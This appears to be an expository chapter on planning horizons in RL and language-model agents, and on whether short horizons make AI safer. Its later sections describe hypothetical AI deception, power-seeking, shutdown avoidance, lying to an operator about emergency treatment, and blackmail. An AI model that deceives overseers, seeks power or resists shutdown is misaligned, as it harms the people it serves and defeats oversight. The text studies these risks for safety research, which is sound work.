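*Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) treats discounting at every time step as a drawback, because an agent with useful long options gains little foresight from them. It proposes discounting once per decision, so that the horizon grows with the length of the options. With a discount of 0.9 per decision, rewards after a 50-step option keep 90% of their weight. The agent looks about 10 decisions ahead, which is about 500 steps if each option lasts 50.

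Harutyunyan and colleagues aim to give options "autonomy over their own timescale". In one of their tests, an agent on a grid chose between a nearby goal worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 2. As they enlarged the grid, the agent with the standard discount did worse, while the agent with the per-decision discount did equally well at every size.

They also derive a per-step discount that is equivalent to the per-decision one, once the rewards and stopping probabilities are adjusted to match. If elapsed time within an option brings no discount of its own, the equivalent is

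κ = 1 − β(1 − γ_d)

Here κ is the equivalent per-step discount, β is again the stopping probability, and γ_d is the discount per decision. With γ_d = 0.9 and β = 0.02, κ is 0.998, which gives an effective horizon of 500 steps. The agent can change this horizon by learning a different stopping rule, even if γ_d stays at 0.9. If it learns to stop a tenth as often, κ rises to 0.9998 and the horizon to 5,000 steps.

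The stock agent's freezer, which costs €100 and adds €5 to every later day's profit, shows how this can change a choice. Suppose that the agent follows routines of a fixed length, and that under per-decision discounting every day within a routine counts equally. (Harutyunyan and colleagues still discount rewards within an option step by step, which would make the figures smaller.)

| Length of one routine | Days covered by ten decisions | Freezer's value, γ = 0.9 per day | Freezer's value, γ = 0.9 per decision |
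|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | −€55 | −€55 |
| 2 days | 20 | −€55 | −€5 |
| 3 days | 30 | −€55 | +€45 |
| 7 days | 70 | −€55 | +€245 |
| 50 days | 500 | −€55 | +€2,395 |

If the discount applies per day, the agent declines the freezer no matter how long its routines last, but if it applies per decision, the agent buys the freezer once its routines last three days. An engineer who checked γ in the second case would still find it set to 0.9.

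A per-decision discount can also push the agent toward longer routines. Each new decision cuts the weight of all later profit by 10%, so an agent that expects profits can raise its score by deciding less often. The shop that makes €1 a day regardless of routine length would score €10 with one-day routines and €500 with 50-day ones. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that their scheme may act like a deliberation cost. Daily losses would instead favor shorter routines, just as they would favor a smaller γ if a selector scored each γ by its own discounted sum.

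A limit on the number of decisions therefore does not limit real time when the agent sets how long each decision lasts. This applies to lookahead depth even under the standard discount, as the two sweeps of the four rooms showed. It also matters for a language model's ten-item plan, where one item may be a command or a month's work, and for training that rewards one step at a time, where someone has to define a step. A designer can restore a limit in real time by discounting each primitive step or by giving every option a timeout, which Sutton and colleagues allow for. If no routine in the shop may run longer than seven days, ten decisions cover at most seventy days.

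## How language-model agents decide how far ahead to plan

Unlike the learners described so far, a language-model agent sets its planning horizon in ordinary text, by writing a plan, a note or an instruction to another program. It can change that horizon at almost any step.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, gives the model a context containing the task, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reasons in text and calls a tool, for example to search a database. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. The context window, the most text the model can take in at once, limits how long the record can get.

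Suppose a language model now does the grocery's ordering. On a Monday evening it can order at once or write a plan first, and the plan can cover only tonight's order or everything up to a holiday three weeks away. If a delivery falls through, the model can keep the plan or replace it. It can also save a note for later sessions, ask a second agent to compare suppliers, schedule its own next session, and decide when the job is finished.

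### Why choosing one step at a time can fail

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) model step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best right now. They tested it on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The part of the database each agent received always contained a path to the answer, so failures came from how the agent chose its steps.

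The researchers compared four methods. The single-step agent follows the best-scoring next link. Beam search keeps the eight best-scoring partial paths. The lookahead agent simulates two steps for each option. Their own method, FLARE, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, judges each simulated path as a whole, takes one real step and then plans again. A "trap" is a first step that scores well but leaves the answer much further away or unreachable.

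| What the researchers measured | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which the first error came | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reached the answer after that error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. Within each set of questions, accuracy fell as the required path got longer, and it fell fastest for the single-step agent. This pattern is less clear between question sets, where the single-step agent and FLARE both lost about 18 points. The single-step agent averaged 78.2% on a set that mostly needs one or two links and 59.8% on a set that usually needs two to four, while FLARE averaged 89.9% and 71.8%.

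Wang and colleagues also prove that a short lookahead can be costly. In a task of H steps, an agent that looks k steps ahead can, in the worst case, fall short of the best possible total by at least

R · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 100-step task, that is 33R for an agent that looks two steps ahead and 9R for one that looks nine steps ahead. The proof places every reward one step beyond the agent's view, which few real tasks would do.

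Besides explicit simulation, training can also build later consequences into an agent's immediate choices, as it did with the stock agent's Q-values. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a standard step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning, which reasoned in text but did not use a search like FLARE's, reached 77.4%.

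### Planning one call or the whole job

The comparison by Otani and colleagues, in which full plans, revised only after a failed call, matched planning one tool call at a time, seems to contradict this result. The accuracy and the input, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), varied by model and question set:

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, one call at a time | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, one call at a time |
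|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Most of the savings from full plans come from reading less, because an agent that plans one call at a time has to reread its instructions and the tool descriptions before every call. It does not always write more. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 198 tokens per KQA Pro question when planning one call at a time and 346 with full plans. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before each reply, wrote 3,577 tokens when planning one call at a time and 1,725 with full plans.

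Gemini-3-Flash did badly when planning one call at a time, partly because it got stuck repeating the same call. This happened on 29.3% of GrailQA questions, compared with 1.9% when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan pushes the model to change its approach. The main exception is the Qwen3 result, which favours planning one call at a time, and Otani and colleagues expect that method to remain useful for exploratory tasks.

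The two studies share some of their questions, and the likely difference between them is what "one step" means. Wang and colleagues' single-step agent chose by scoring only the next link. In the other study, the agent that planned one call at a time saw the whole question and all earlier results before each call, so it could think several steps ahead while writing down only one. It could also retry after a failed call. The number of steps an agent writes down is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead it reasons.

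### Deciding whether to plan

In both studies, the designers set the horizon. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained an agent to decide at each step whether to write a new plan. Its reply contains either a plan followed by an action or just an action, in which case the old plan stays in its context. In principle, a new plan is worth writing when

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

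V is the future reward the agent can expect under a plan, and E means the expected value. Instability is a drawback because an agent that replans too often keeps changing direction. In a maze-like test, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most. Reinforcement learning favours the planning decisions that lead to more reward, without the model calculating these quantities.

When asked to plan only when necessary, an untrained model tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore had a large model play 1,024 games of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and plan every 2 to 12 steps. They trained a smaller model to imitate those games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

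| Model | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small, examples and practice | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Small, examples and practice | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |
| Small, practice only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |

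The small model that chose when to plan slightly outscored the best large one while writing 85% less text. Without the examples, the same model scored lower when it was free to plan than the 0.274 it scored when it practised without planning. A separate language model classified 20% of the successful agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as dropped for a good reason, such as meeting a monster.

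The choice was sensitive to training settings. In early trials, penalties for faults such as frequent planning often made the agent stop planning entirely. Paglieri and colleagues later penalized it for each token of a plan. It planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that the agent had absorbed the planning into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It may also have needed fewer plans once it knew the game. Either way, penalizing written plans does not reliably reduce foresight and may only make it harder to see.

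Written plans also let people steer the agent. After reinforcement learning, the agent followed human-written plans well enough to collect a diamond and complete the game, which it had never done alone. The designers kept the discount factor at 1 throughout training, so the agent's choice of when to plan did not change how much later rewards counted.

### Choosing how many steps to simulate

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how many steps to simulate before each action. This number, K, ranges from 0 to a fixed maximum. A second language model, trained to predict what happens after each action, serves as the simulator. The agent proposes an action, the simulator predicts the result, and they repeat this K times. The agent then reads the simulated sequence and chooses its real action. If K is 0, it acts without simulating.

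In the simpler version, a prompt asks the model to pick K. The other version learns to pick it, which requires examples of good choices. Since records of expert behavior don't include any, the researchers tried every K at each recorded step and kept the one with the highest value of

log p(expert's action, given K simulated steps) − λK

The chosen depth is the one that best helps the model predict the expert's action, after a penalty of λ for each simulated step. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both the depth and the actions, and deducts 0.2 from the reward for each simulated step. The task's own reward for an action is between 0 and 1, so the penalty for five simulated steps equals the largest reward the next action could earn.

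On ALFWorld, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 19.3% of the time with standard step-by-step prompting and 41.4% when a prompt let it choose how many steps ahead to simulate. Training on expert examples without simulation raised success to 70.7%, and the full method reached 88.6%. Without its reinforcement learning stage, the full method reached 71.4%. That stage trained the agent's actions as well as its choice of depth, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better depths. A more direct test compared the agent's chosen depths with random ones, and the agent's choices led to more successes with less computation. The trained agent used about a fifth of the extra tokens it would have used by always simulating to the maximum depth.

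Success peaked at three simulated steps because the simulator's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar peak at medium depth when the simulator was accurate but computation was limited.

The designers capped K at 3 to 8 steps, depending on the task, which is between half and three quarters of an average task's length. They also fixed the discount factor at 0.99. The agent could therefore choose its lookahead depth, subject to the cap and a penalty, but could not control which rewards counted.

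### Choosing the level of detail

A plan can become longer by adding detail without reaching further into the future. *From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaPlan-H, a planner that first writes a rough plan for the whole task and can then rewrite it in more detail, using up to three levels. For the grocery, the first level might be to stock up before the holiday, the second might list the products, and the third might list each evening's orders, with all three plans ending on the same day.

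To teach the planner how much detail to use, the researchers had GPT-4o write five three-level plans for each training task. A small model then tried each plan several times at one, two and three levels of detail. The researchers kept the plan that earned the most reward, preferring fewer levels, and trained the planner to produce plans like it. They then refined the planner with pairs of better and worse plans. In effect, they measured a task's difficulty by how much detail this small model needed.

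On tasks outside the training set, the same small model earned these average scores, out of 1:

| Levels of detail | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Always two | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Always three | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Planner chooses | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Letting the planner choose how many levels to write clearly helped on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, always writing three levels scored slightly higher, so the only possible advantage of choosing there was a shorter plan.

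### Pursuing a goal beyond one session

The choices described so far affect how an agent plans a task, but not when the task ends. If the harness clears the context at that point, the plan is lost too. To pursue a goal for longer, an agent needs something that remains after the session and leads to further action.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for work that takes days or weeks. Such a job outlasts the model's context window, the running process and the attention of the person who set the goal (the principal). It also lasts long enough that some part of the system will fail.

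The harness preserves the goal between sessions by storing everything important in files. A clock starts a new session of the main agent, which reads a short summary of the current state, the principal's earlier decisions and the plan. The agent applies rules written in advance, decides what to do, acts, and updates the summary. The harness does not let the session end until the update is saved. Before finishing, the agent writes down how long to wait until the next session. A watchdog program restarts the agent if it crashes but stops after repeated restarts.

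The files must stay short enough to read. The main agent may read at most forty lines of any log and must delegate the rest. It gives each sub-agent a written brief with the task, the goal, the constraints and what to return. For open-ended work, the sub-agent records its plan and results after each trial, and the main agent periodically updates the sub-agent's instructions. In one case, a training job still took 958 seconds per step after three unsupervised sub-agent sessions. Another sub-agent, given new instructions every thirty minutes, cut this to 180 seconds.

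Nijkamp and colleagues used the harness to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning. The work took ten days, eight of them under the clock, and a person checked in about once a day. The main agent ran 211 sessions, or roughly one an hour while the clock was running, and its context was reset 47 times. It started 438 sub-agent sessions and referred 25 matters to the person. It used 2,215 hours of computing on graphics processors, out of a limit of 3,000. (The ten days are elapsed time, not a task time horizon of the kind METR measures.)

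The agent's behavior also changed while the model's weights stayed the same. When a sub-agent stopped watching a job that was still running, the main agent added a rule against this to every later brief. After it happened again, the harness began to block sub-agents from stopping early, and the problem did not recur. This was a single project with no comparison system, so it shows that the design can work but not how much each part contributed.

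The stock agent's choices can be sorted by whether they change only its lookahead or also how long it can pursue a goal:

| Choice | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and how far to plan | Project sales up to the holiday before ordering tonight | Lookahead depth |
| When to replan | Write a new plan after a missed delivery | How long it relies on one plan |
| What to store | Save a note to set aside €10 a night for a freezer | Whether later sessions can take up the goal |
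| What to delegate | Have a second agent negotiate with suppliers | How much work continues outside its own context |
| When to run again | Schedule a session for tomorrow evening | Whether it acts again without a request |
| When to stop | Keep the job open until the freezer arrives | How long the work continues |

An agent can do more with memory and scheduling together than with either alone. A saved note has no effect until a session reads it, and a scheduled session without the note may have no record of the freezer. With both, the agent can save €100 in ten nights without planning beyond the current evening, because each session only has to read the note, set aside €10 and schedule the next one. A limit on lookahead depth therefore does not limit how long an agent can pursue a goal. Conversely, an agent can simulate a year of sales to choose tonight's order and then keep no record for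 tomorrow.

In the ten-day project, the person supplied the goal, and the files also preserved the limits on what the agent could do. Nijkamp and colleagues note that when an agent summarizes its context to save space, it can silently drop such limits. Written memory can therefore help keep an agent within its job. But unless someone checked what went into the files, they would equally preserve a goal the agent had added for itself.

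The agent in that project chose its waiting times without being trained to do so. Nijkamp and colleagues propose that a learned policy could eventually set them, while the harness continues to enforce checks. That policy would be a horizon selector, and its selection criterion would determine whether it learned to return only when work was due or to keep a project going for as long as possible.

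## Why a short horizon is thought to make an agent safer

A selector judged on long-run results tends to lengthen an agent's horizon as the agent gathers data. Some proposals for safe AI would instead keep the horizon short, on the theory that an agent that gives no weight to the distant future has little to gain from deceiving people, collecting power or interfering with the world outside its task. Researchers have worked out three versions of this idea in some detail. Each relies on the horizon staying short whatever the agent learns or does.

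### Deception as a trade between now and later

Researchers call an agent deceptively aligned if it behaves well during training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Suppose the stock agent has come to value selling yoghurt above everything else. While the owner checks its orders, it orders a sensible mix, because a fridge full of yoghurt would lead the owner to retrain it. Once the checks stop, it orders nothing but yoghurt. Each sensible order meant selling less yoghurt at the time, so the agent had reason to place it only if it also valued the yoghurt it could sell later.

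*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay about short-sighted agents, describes deception in this way, as giving up reward now for reward later. The argument that a myopic agent will not deceive then has three premises:

1. Deception costs the agent something in the current episode and pays off only in later ones.
2. The agent gives no weight to anything after the current episode.
3. The horizon is fixed: the agent still gives later episodes no weight when it gets a chance to deceive.

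The essay illustrates the argument with a button that gives the agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode presses it every time. Over 100 episodes it collects 100 points and loses 990, for a total of −890, while an agent that never pressed would end with 0. The essay nevertheless presents pressing as the desired behavior, because an agent that refuses is giving up reward now to get more later, which is the same trade that deception requires.

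Even a slightly longer horizon would make the argument fail. If the agent gives the next episode a weight of w relative to the current one, pressing is worth 1 − 10w, so the agent stops pressing once w exceeds 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to agents that learn to imitate a person. A far-sighted imitator might give someone an overly simple plan, even though this is a poor imitation, because the person would be easier to imitate while carrying it out. A myopic imitator has no reason to do this, because it doesn't take its later performance into account.

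### Power pays off late

Money, information, access and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and many worries about advanced AI start from it. But the benefits of gaining power usually take time to outweigh the effort.

Suppose the stock agent could spend €100 tonight on a contract that puts it in charge of all the shop's supplier accounts, and that this control would earn an extra €5 on every later day. The figures are the same as for the freezer, so the agent declines at γ = 0.9 and accepts at γ = 0.99. The break-even point is about 0.952, an effective horizon of 21 days. The safety argument is that gaining power requires a sacrifice now and brings benefits slowly, so an agent with a low γ will pass it up because it gives later benefits little weight. In this example, the fixed-horizon premise is that γ stays below the break-even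 point.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put such ideas into mathematical form. They define the power of a situation s by how much reward an ideal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can expect when it starts from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

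In one of their examples, the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Neither figure depends on γ, because the fraction in front cancels the effect of the horizon. Without that fraction, the benefit of being in the second position rather than the first is γ/(1 − γ) times the difference of 1/6:

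| γ | Average gain in discounted reward from avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 16.5 |

The reward for a single step is at most 1, so staying on is worth, on average, more than sixteen times the largest one-step reward at γ = 0.99 and about 2% of that reward at γ = 0.1. This supports the safety argument, because an agent that discounts steeply would give up far less reward to stay on. It would still tend to stay on if it could do so without giving up any reward.

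Turner and colleagues also studied which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They take a reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions make each action optimal. Keeping options open has the highest count, or ties for it, at every γ, provided that the part of the environment with more options contains a copy of the part with fewer. The researchers describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest next reward, so if all rewards come from the same distribution, each direction is equally likely to lead to it, and the tendency to keep options open disappears.

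Their results about shutdown apply to many more environments, but they proved them only for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains that earlier theorems also assumed no discounting. An agent with γ = 1 tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one of many states it could end up in. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who is caught stays in a "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They do not show how fast the tendency fades as γ falls, which a designer would need to know to pick a safe value.

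A low γ also gives no protection if the reward itself already includes later consequences. Turner (2022) proved that whatever policies are optimal at one γ between 0 and 1, some other reward function makes the same policies optimal at any other γ in that range. One way to build it is to set

R′(s) = V*(s) − γ′ · (the best expected V* one step later)

where γ′ is the new discount factor and V* is the optimal value under the old one. The best discounted total under the new reward is then V* again, so the agent ranks its actions as before. In the shop, an owner who credited the agent tonight with €495 for the freezer's future earnings would get an agent that buys the freezer even at γ = 0.

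Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems show about real danger. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that "power" here means being well placed to reach one's goals, which could include helping people. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same counting method, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. Either designers can easily remove the threat by building a Dreamland, or counting options is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

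*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic. It notes that the theorems assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards, and it studies agents that value only final outcomes, with no discounting. Power is still useful for most goals in this setting, but the agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give, so power predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. This setting may describe language-model agents better, since they have no explicit discount factor γ for a designer to lower.

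Turner has also become critical of the original approach. In a note added in 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early post about the results, he calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up paper, drops the assumption that agents act optimally and finds similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-making that can easily be redirected from one goal to another. The arithmetic of discounting is therefore sound for an agent that maximizes a discounted reward, but it is much weaker evidence about a trained neural network.

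### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), which relies on physical walls as well as a short horizon. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed maximum number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and each remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and locks the door.

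BoMAI does not discount within an episode, so it can plan patiently up to the last step. The argument that it has no use for power outside the room is as follows:

1. No effect of BoMAI's actions can leave the room until the door opens.
2. By the time the door opens, all the rewards for the episode are settled.
3. The horizon is fixed: BoMAI always chooses actions to maximize the current episode's reward and nothing else.

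BoMAI cannot extend an episode beyond the limit. It can end one early by printing something that makes the operator leave, but it then loses the remaining rewards.

This argument shows that outside power would be useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI must also predict that. It learns by keeping a large collection of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and what reward it will get. In each episode it plans with the most probable one. Cohen and colleagues point out that one world-model may represent the reward as the number the operator enters, while another may represent it as the number stored in the computer's memory. The two make the same predictions if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But the second is dangerous because, under it, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

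Experience cannot rule out the second model, so the design makes it less probable from the start. A world-model that uses ℓ cells of memory to predict events during an episode gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Memory used to work out what happens between episodes carries no penalty. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. This favors models in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens, because during the episode they need memory only for the room.

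Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. Their safety theorem is

P(from some episode on, BoMAI plans only with benign world-models) → 1 as β → 0

The proof starts from the fact that with a small enough β, BoMAI will probably discard every model that needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The models it keeps using become more and more accurate. If every accurate model that isn't benign needs the extra memory, only benign models remain.

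Cohen and colleagues call that last condition the Space Requirements Assumption. As partial evidence for it, they found that the better reinforcement learners in a public ranking used more memory in larger environments. They also assume that BoMAI's collection includes a true model of the world and that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. The share of these episodes falls toward zero, and a second theorem shows that BoMAI's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's would be.

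The safety theorem applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The algorithm is a model of how a safe design could work, but engineers could not build it. They call it "wildly intractable" because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

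### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

The deception and power arguments depend on a short preference horizon, and a short optimization horizon does not guarantee one, as *Open Problems with Myopia* warns. Suppose the owner trains a language model by scoring each order the same evening, with no credit for later results. One model might learn to value a good score that evening, while another might learn to value the shop's success over many years and to expect that orders which help the shop will also score well. If both place the same orders, they get the same scores, and training favors neither.

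Scoring a model over a short horizon can even teach it habits that are useful over a long one. An owner who judges orders by their likely consequences will approve of keeping cash in reserve and staying on good terms with suppliers. A model that learns to do these things whenever it can has learned to gather resources.

Defenders of short-sighted training accept that it doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking, but argue that it makes errors less dangerous. If the owner rewards results and has defined them slightly wrongly, a capable agent may find a strange strategy that exploits the mistake. If the owner has to approve each step, the agent gains nothing from a strange step that the owner rejects. Critics answer that an owner who rewards results could also withhold rewards for strange steps. The dispute is largely about whether people judge proposed actions more reliably than they define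 rewards. Experiments with MONA, a training method that fixes a short horizon, provide some evidence on this question.

This objection is less of a problem for BoMAI, because its program specifies exactly what it maximizes. But a practical version would have to approximate that program, and the approximation could break the safety result. Cohen discussed this risk in the comments on an earlier online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and thought it would most likely come from learned components with aims of their own.

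### Cooperation between time steps

An agent may refuse to press the button even if it counts only the current episode. Suppose that the agents in all episodes reason alike and know it. Then either they all press or none of them do. If they all press, each gets +1 for its own press and −10 from the previous agent's press, a total of −9. If none press, each gets 0. So each agent does better if they all refuse, even though none gives any weight to later episodes. Treating the choices of similar agents as linked to one's own is called superrationality.

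Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. In another version of the example, pressing gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to already being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refuses if p is above 10%. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell whether it is in training or already in use might deceive its trainers because it could be in the situation where deception would benefit it.

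*Open Problems with Myopia* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In its version, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each −1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Defecting never does worse than cooperating and sometimes does better. But if the game has a 50% chance of swapping the two players' moves, a player facing a cooperator expects 1 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting. A player facing a defector expects 0.5 from cooperating and −1 from defecting. Selfish players then cooperate, because neither knows which of the two moves will count as their own.

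An agent might also suspect that its past self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. The agent can take 1 point for itself and end the game, or give up 1 point so that the previous episode's agent gets 10. If it thinks that deferring to its past self makes it more likely to exist, it may give up the point.

One reply is to build agents that don't reason like this. The essay calls the missing theory "dumb decision theory" and lists its requirements, such as that an agent should always defect against copies of itself and never doubt which step it is in. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets many of these requirements. An agent that follows it presses the button, because pressing now cannot change what earlier agents did. A separate problem is that the agent might still choose to rewrite itself into one that cooperates.

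Another reply is that training may already favor pressing. A commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient methods, which reinforce individual actions according to the reward that follows, train agents to press. A press adds 1 to the current episode's reward whatever earlier agents did. Selecting whole agents by their total reward over many episodes would have the opposite effect, because agents that refuse average 0 per episode and agents that press average about −9. The short horizon therefore depends on how people select among agents as well as on how they train each one.

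Another commenter doubts that designers can control an agent's beliefs so precisely. An agent could, for example, be certain that it lives in a simulation and be wrong. The commenter expects that making an agent reliably "dumb" in the required ways would be about as hard as aligning it.

### Short-sighted goals that are still harmful

A short horizon limits when results count but not which results the agent wants. An agent could have the myopic goal of not pressing the button, and would then behave just like a far-sighted one. Any series of actions fulfils some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. A more worrying example is an agent whose goal at every step is to do well in the training process. It might perform perfectly in training, act myopically throughout, and still be unsafe. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that this is unlikely in practice,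 because such a goal is more complicated than most things designers would train for, and training probably wouldn't reach it through a series of small improvements.

A myopic agent can also misunderstand its task, and its short horizon does nothing to correct the mistake. For example, an imitator that sees a person buy paperclips might conclude that people want as many paperclips as possible and act on that.

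An agent can also benefit immediately from causing harm. If the stock agent is rewarded for the owner's approval tonight, it gains by misleading the owner tonight. One proposed remedy is to have the overseer judge an action without being exposed to its effects, but judging an action requires information about it. The essay adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer may be persuaded by the novel if they read it, but can't predict its effect on other readers if they don't. If the overseer rejects anything unclear, the agent can take only actions with simple and immediate benefits.

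BoMAI has the same weakness, since it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI earns more reward by saying no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital ends the episode and stops the rewards. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room.

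Cohen and colleagues argue that wrong answers are manageable if the agent has no goals outside the room, because people can then improve the system by trial and error. For example, operators who find that an earlier answer was wrong could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best case against its new proposal, and so become better judges. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterward. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing.

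### Long-term work from short-sighted agents

Even a safe short-sighted agent may be too limited for people to want. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith expects strong pressure to build agents with longer-term goals, because people want things like the highest possible profit in a year's time. Safety training often aims at the distant future too. A company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

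Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a similar concern about BoMAI. He argued that a person whose adviser gives answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted advisers. Cohen suggested addressing this by rewarding BoMAI for answers that help the operator make accurate predictions. After reading an answer, the operator would predict the result of a randomly chosen question, such as whether a certain chemical blocks a certain protein, and BoMAI's reward would depend on a later check of that prediction. In BoMAI's world-models, the correct result would not depend on its answer, so it would have no incentive to change the outside world to match. Cohen was not confident that this would work.

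Carlsmith replies that a short-sighted agent can contribute to a long-term goal if people can recognize good steps toward it. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes one step at a time and values only the immediate reward for each proposal. If the person can tell good steps from bad ones, and the AI isn't powerful enough to seize control of its reward, its best strategy is to propose good steps. The steps together may achieve something the person could never have planned alone. If the person misjudges a step, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, which is less dangerous than a plan to take over.

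Carlsmith thinks much safety research could work this way, including short experiments, security tests and searches for bugs, but considers several concerns fair. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check, and designers may lack the control over an agent's goals needed to make it short-sighted. Someone could also turn a powerful short-sighted agent into a long-term planner fairly easily. Even if step-by-step supervision works, developers may prefer to train long-horizon agents directly because they perform better. Carlsmith thinks people may well train agents with long-term goals anyway.

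### When a short horizon encourages risk

A short horizon can also make an agent gamble. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that have a budget that rises and falls with their rewards and that must stop when it reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than its remaining budget, even if its principal has to bear further losses. With many rounds ahead, an agent with a small budget avoids risk, because running out would mean losing all its later rewards. Near the end of its horizon, it has few later rewards left to lose, so it may prefer a gamble.

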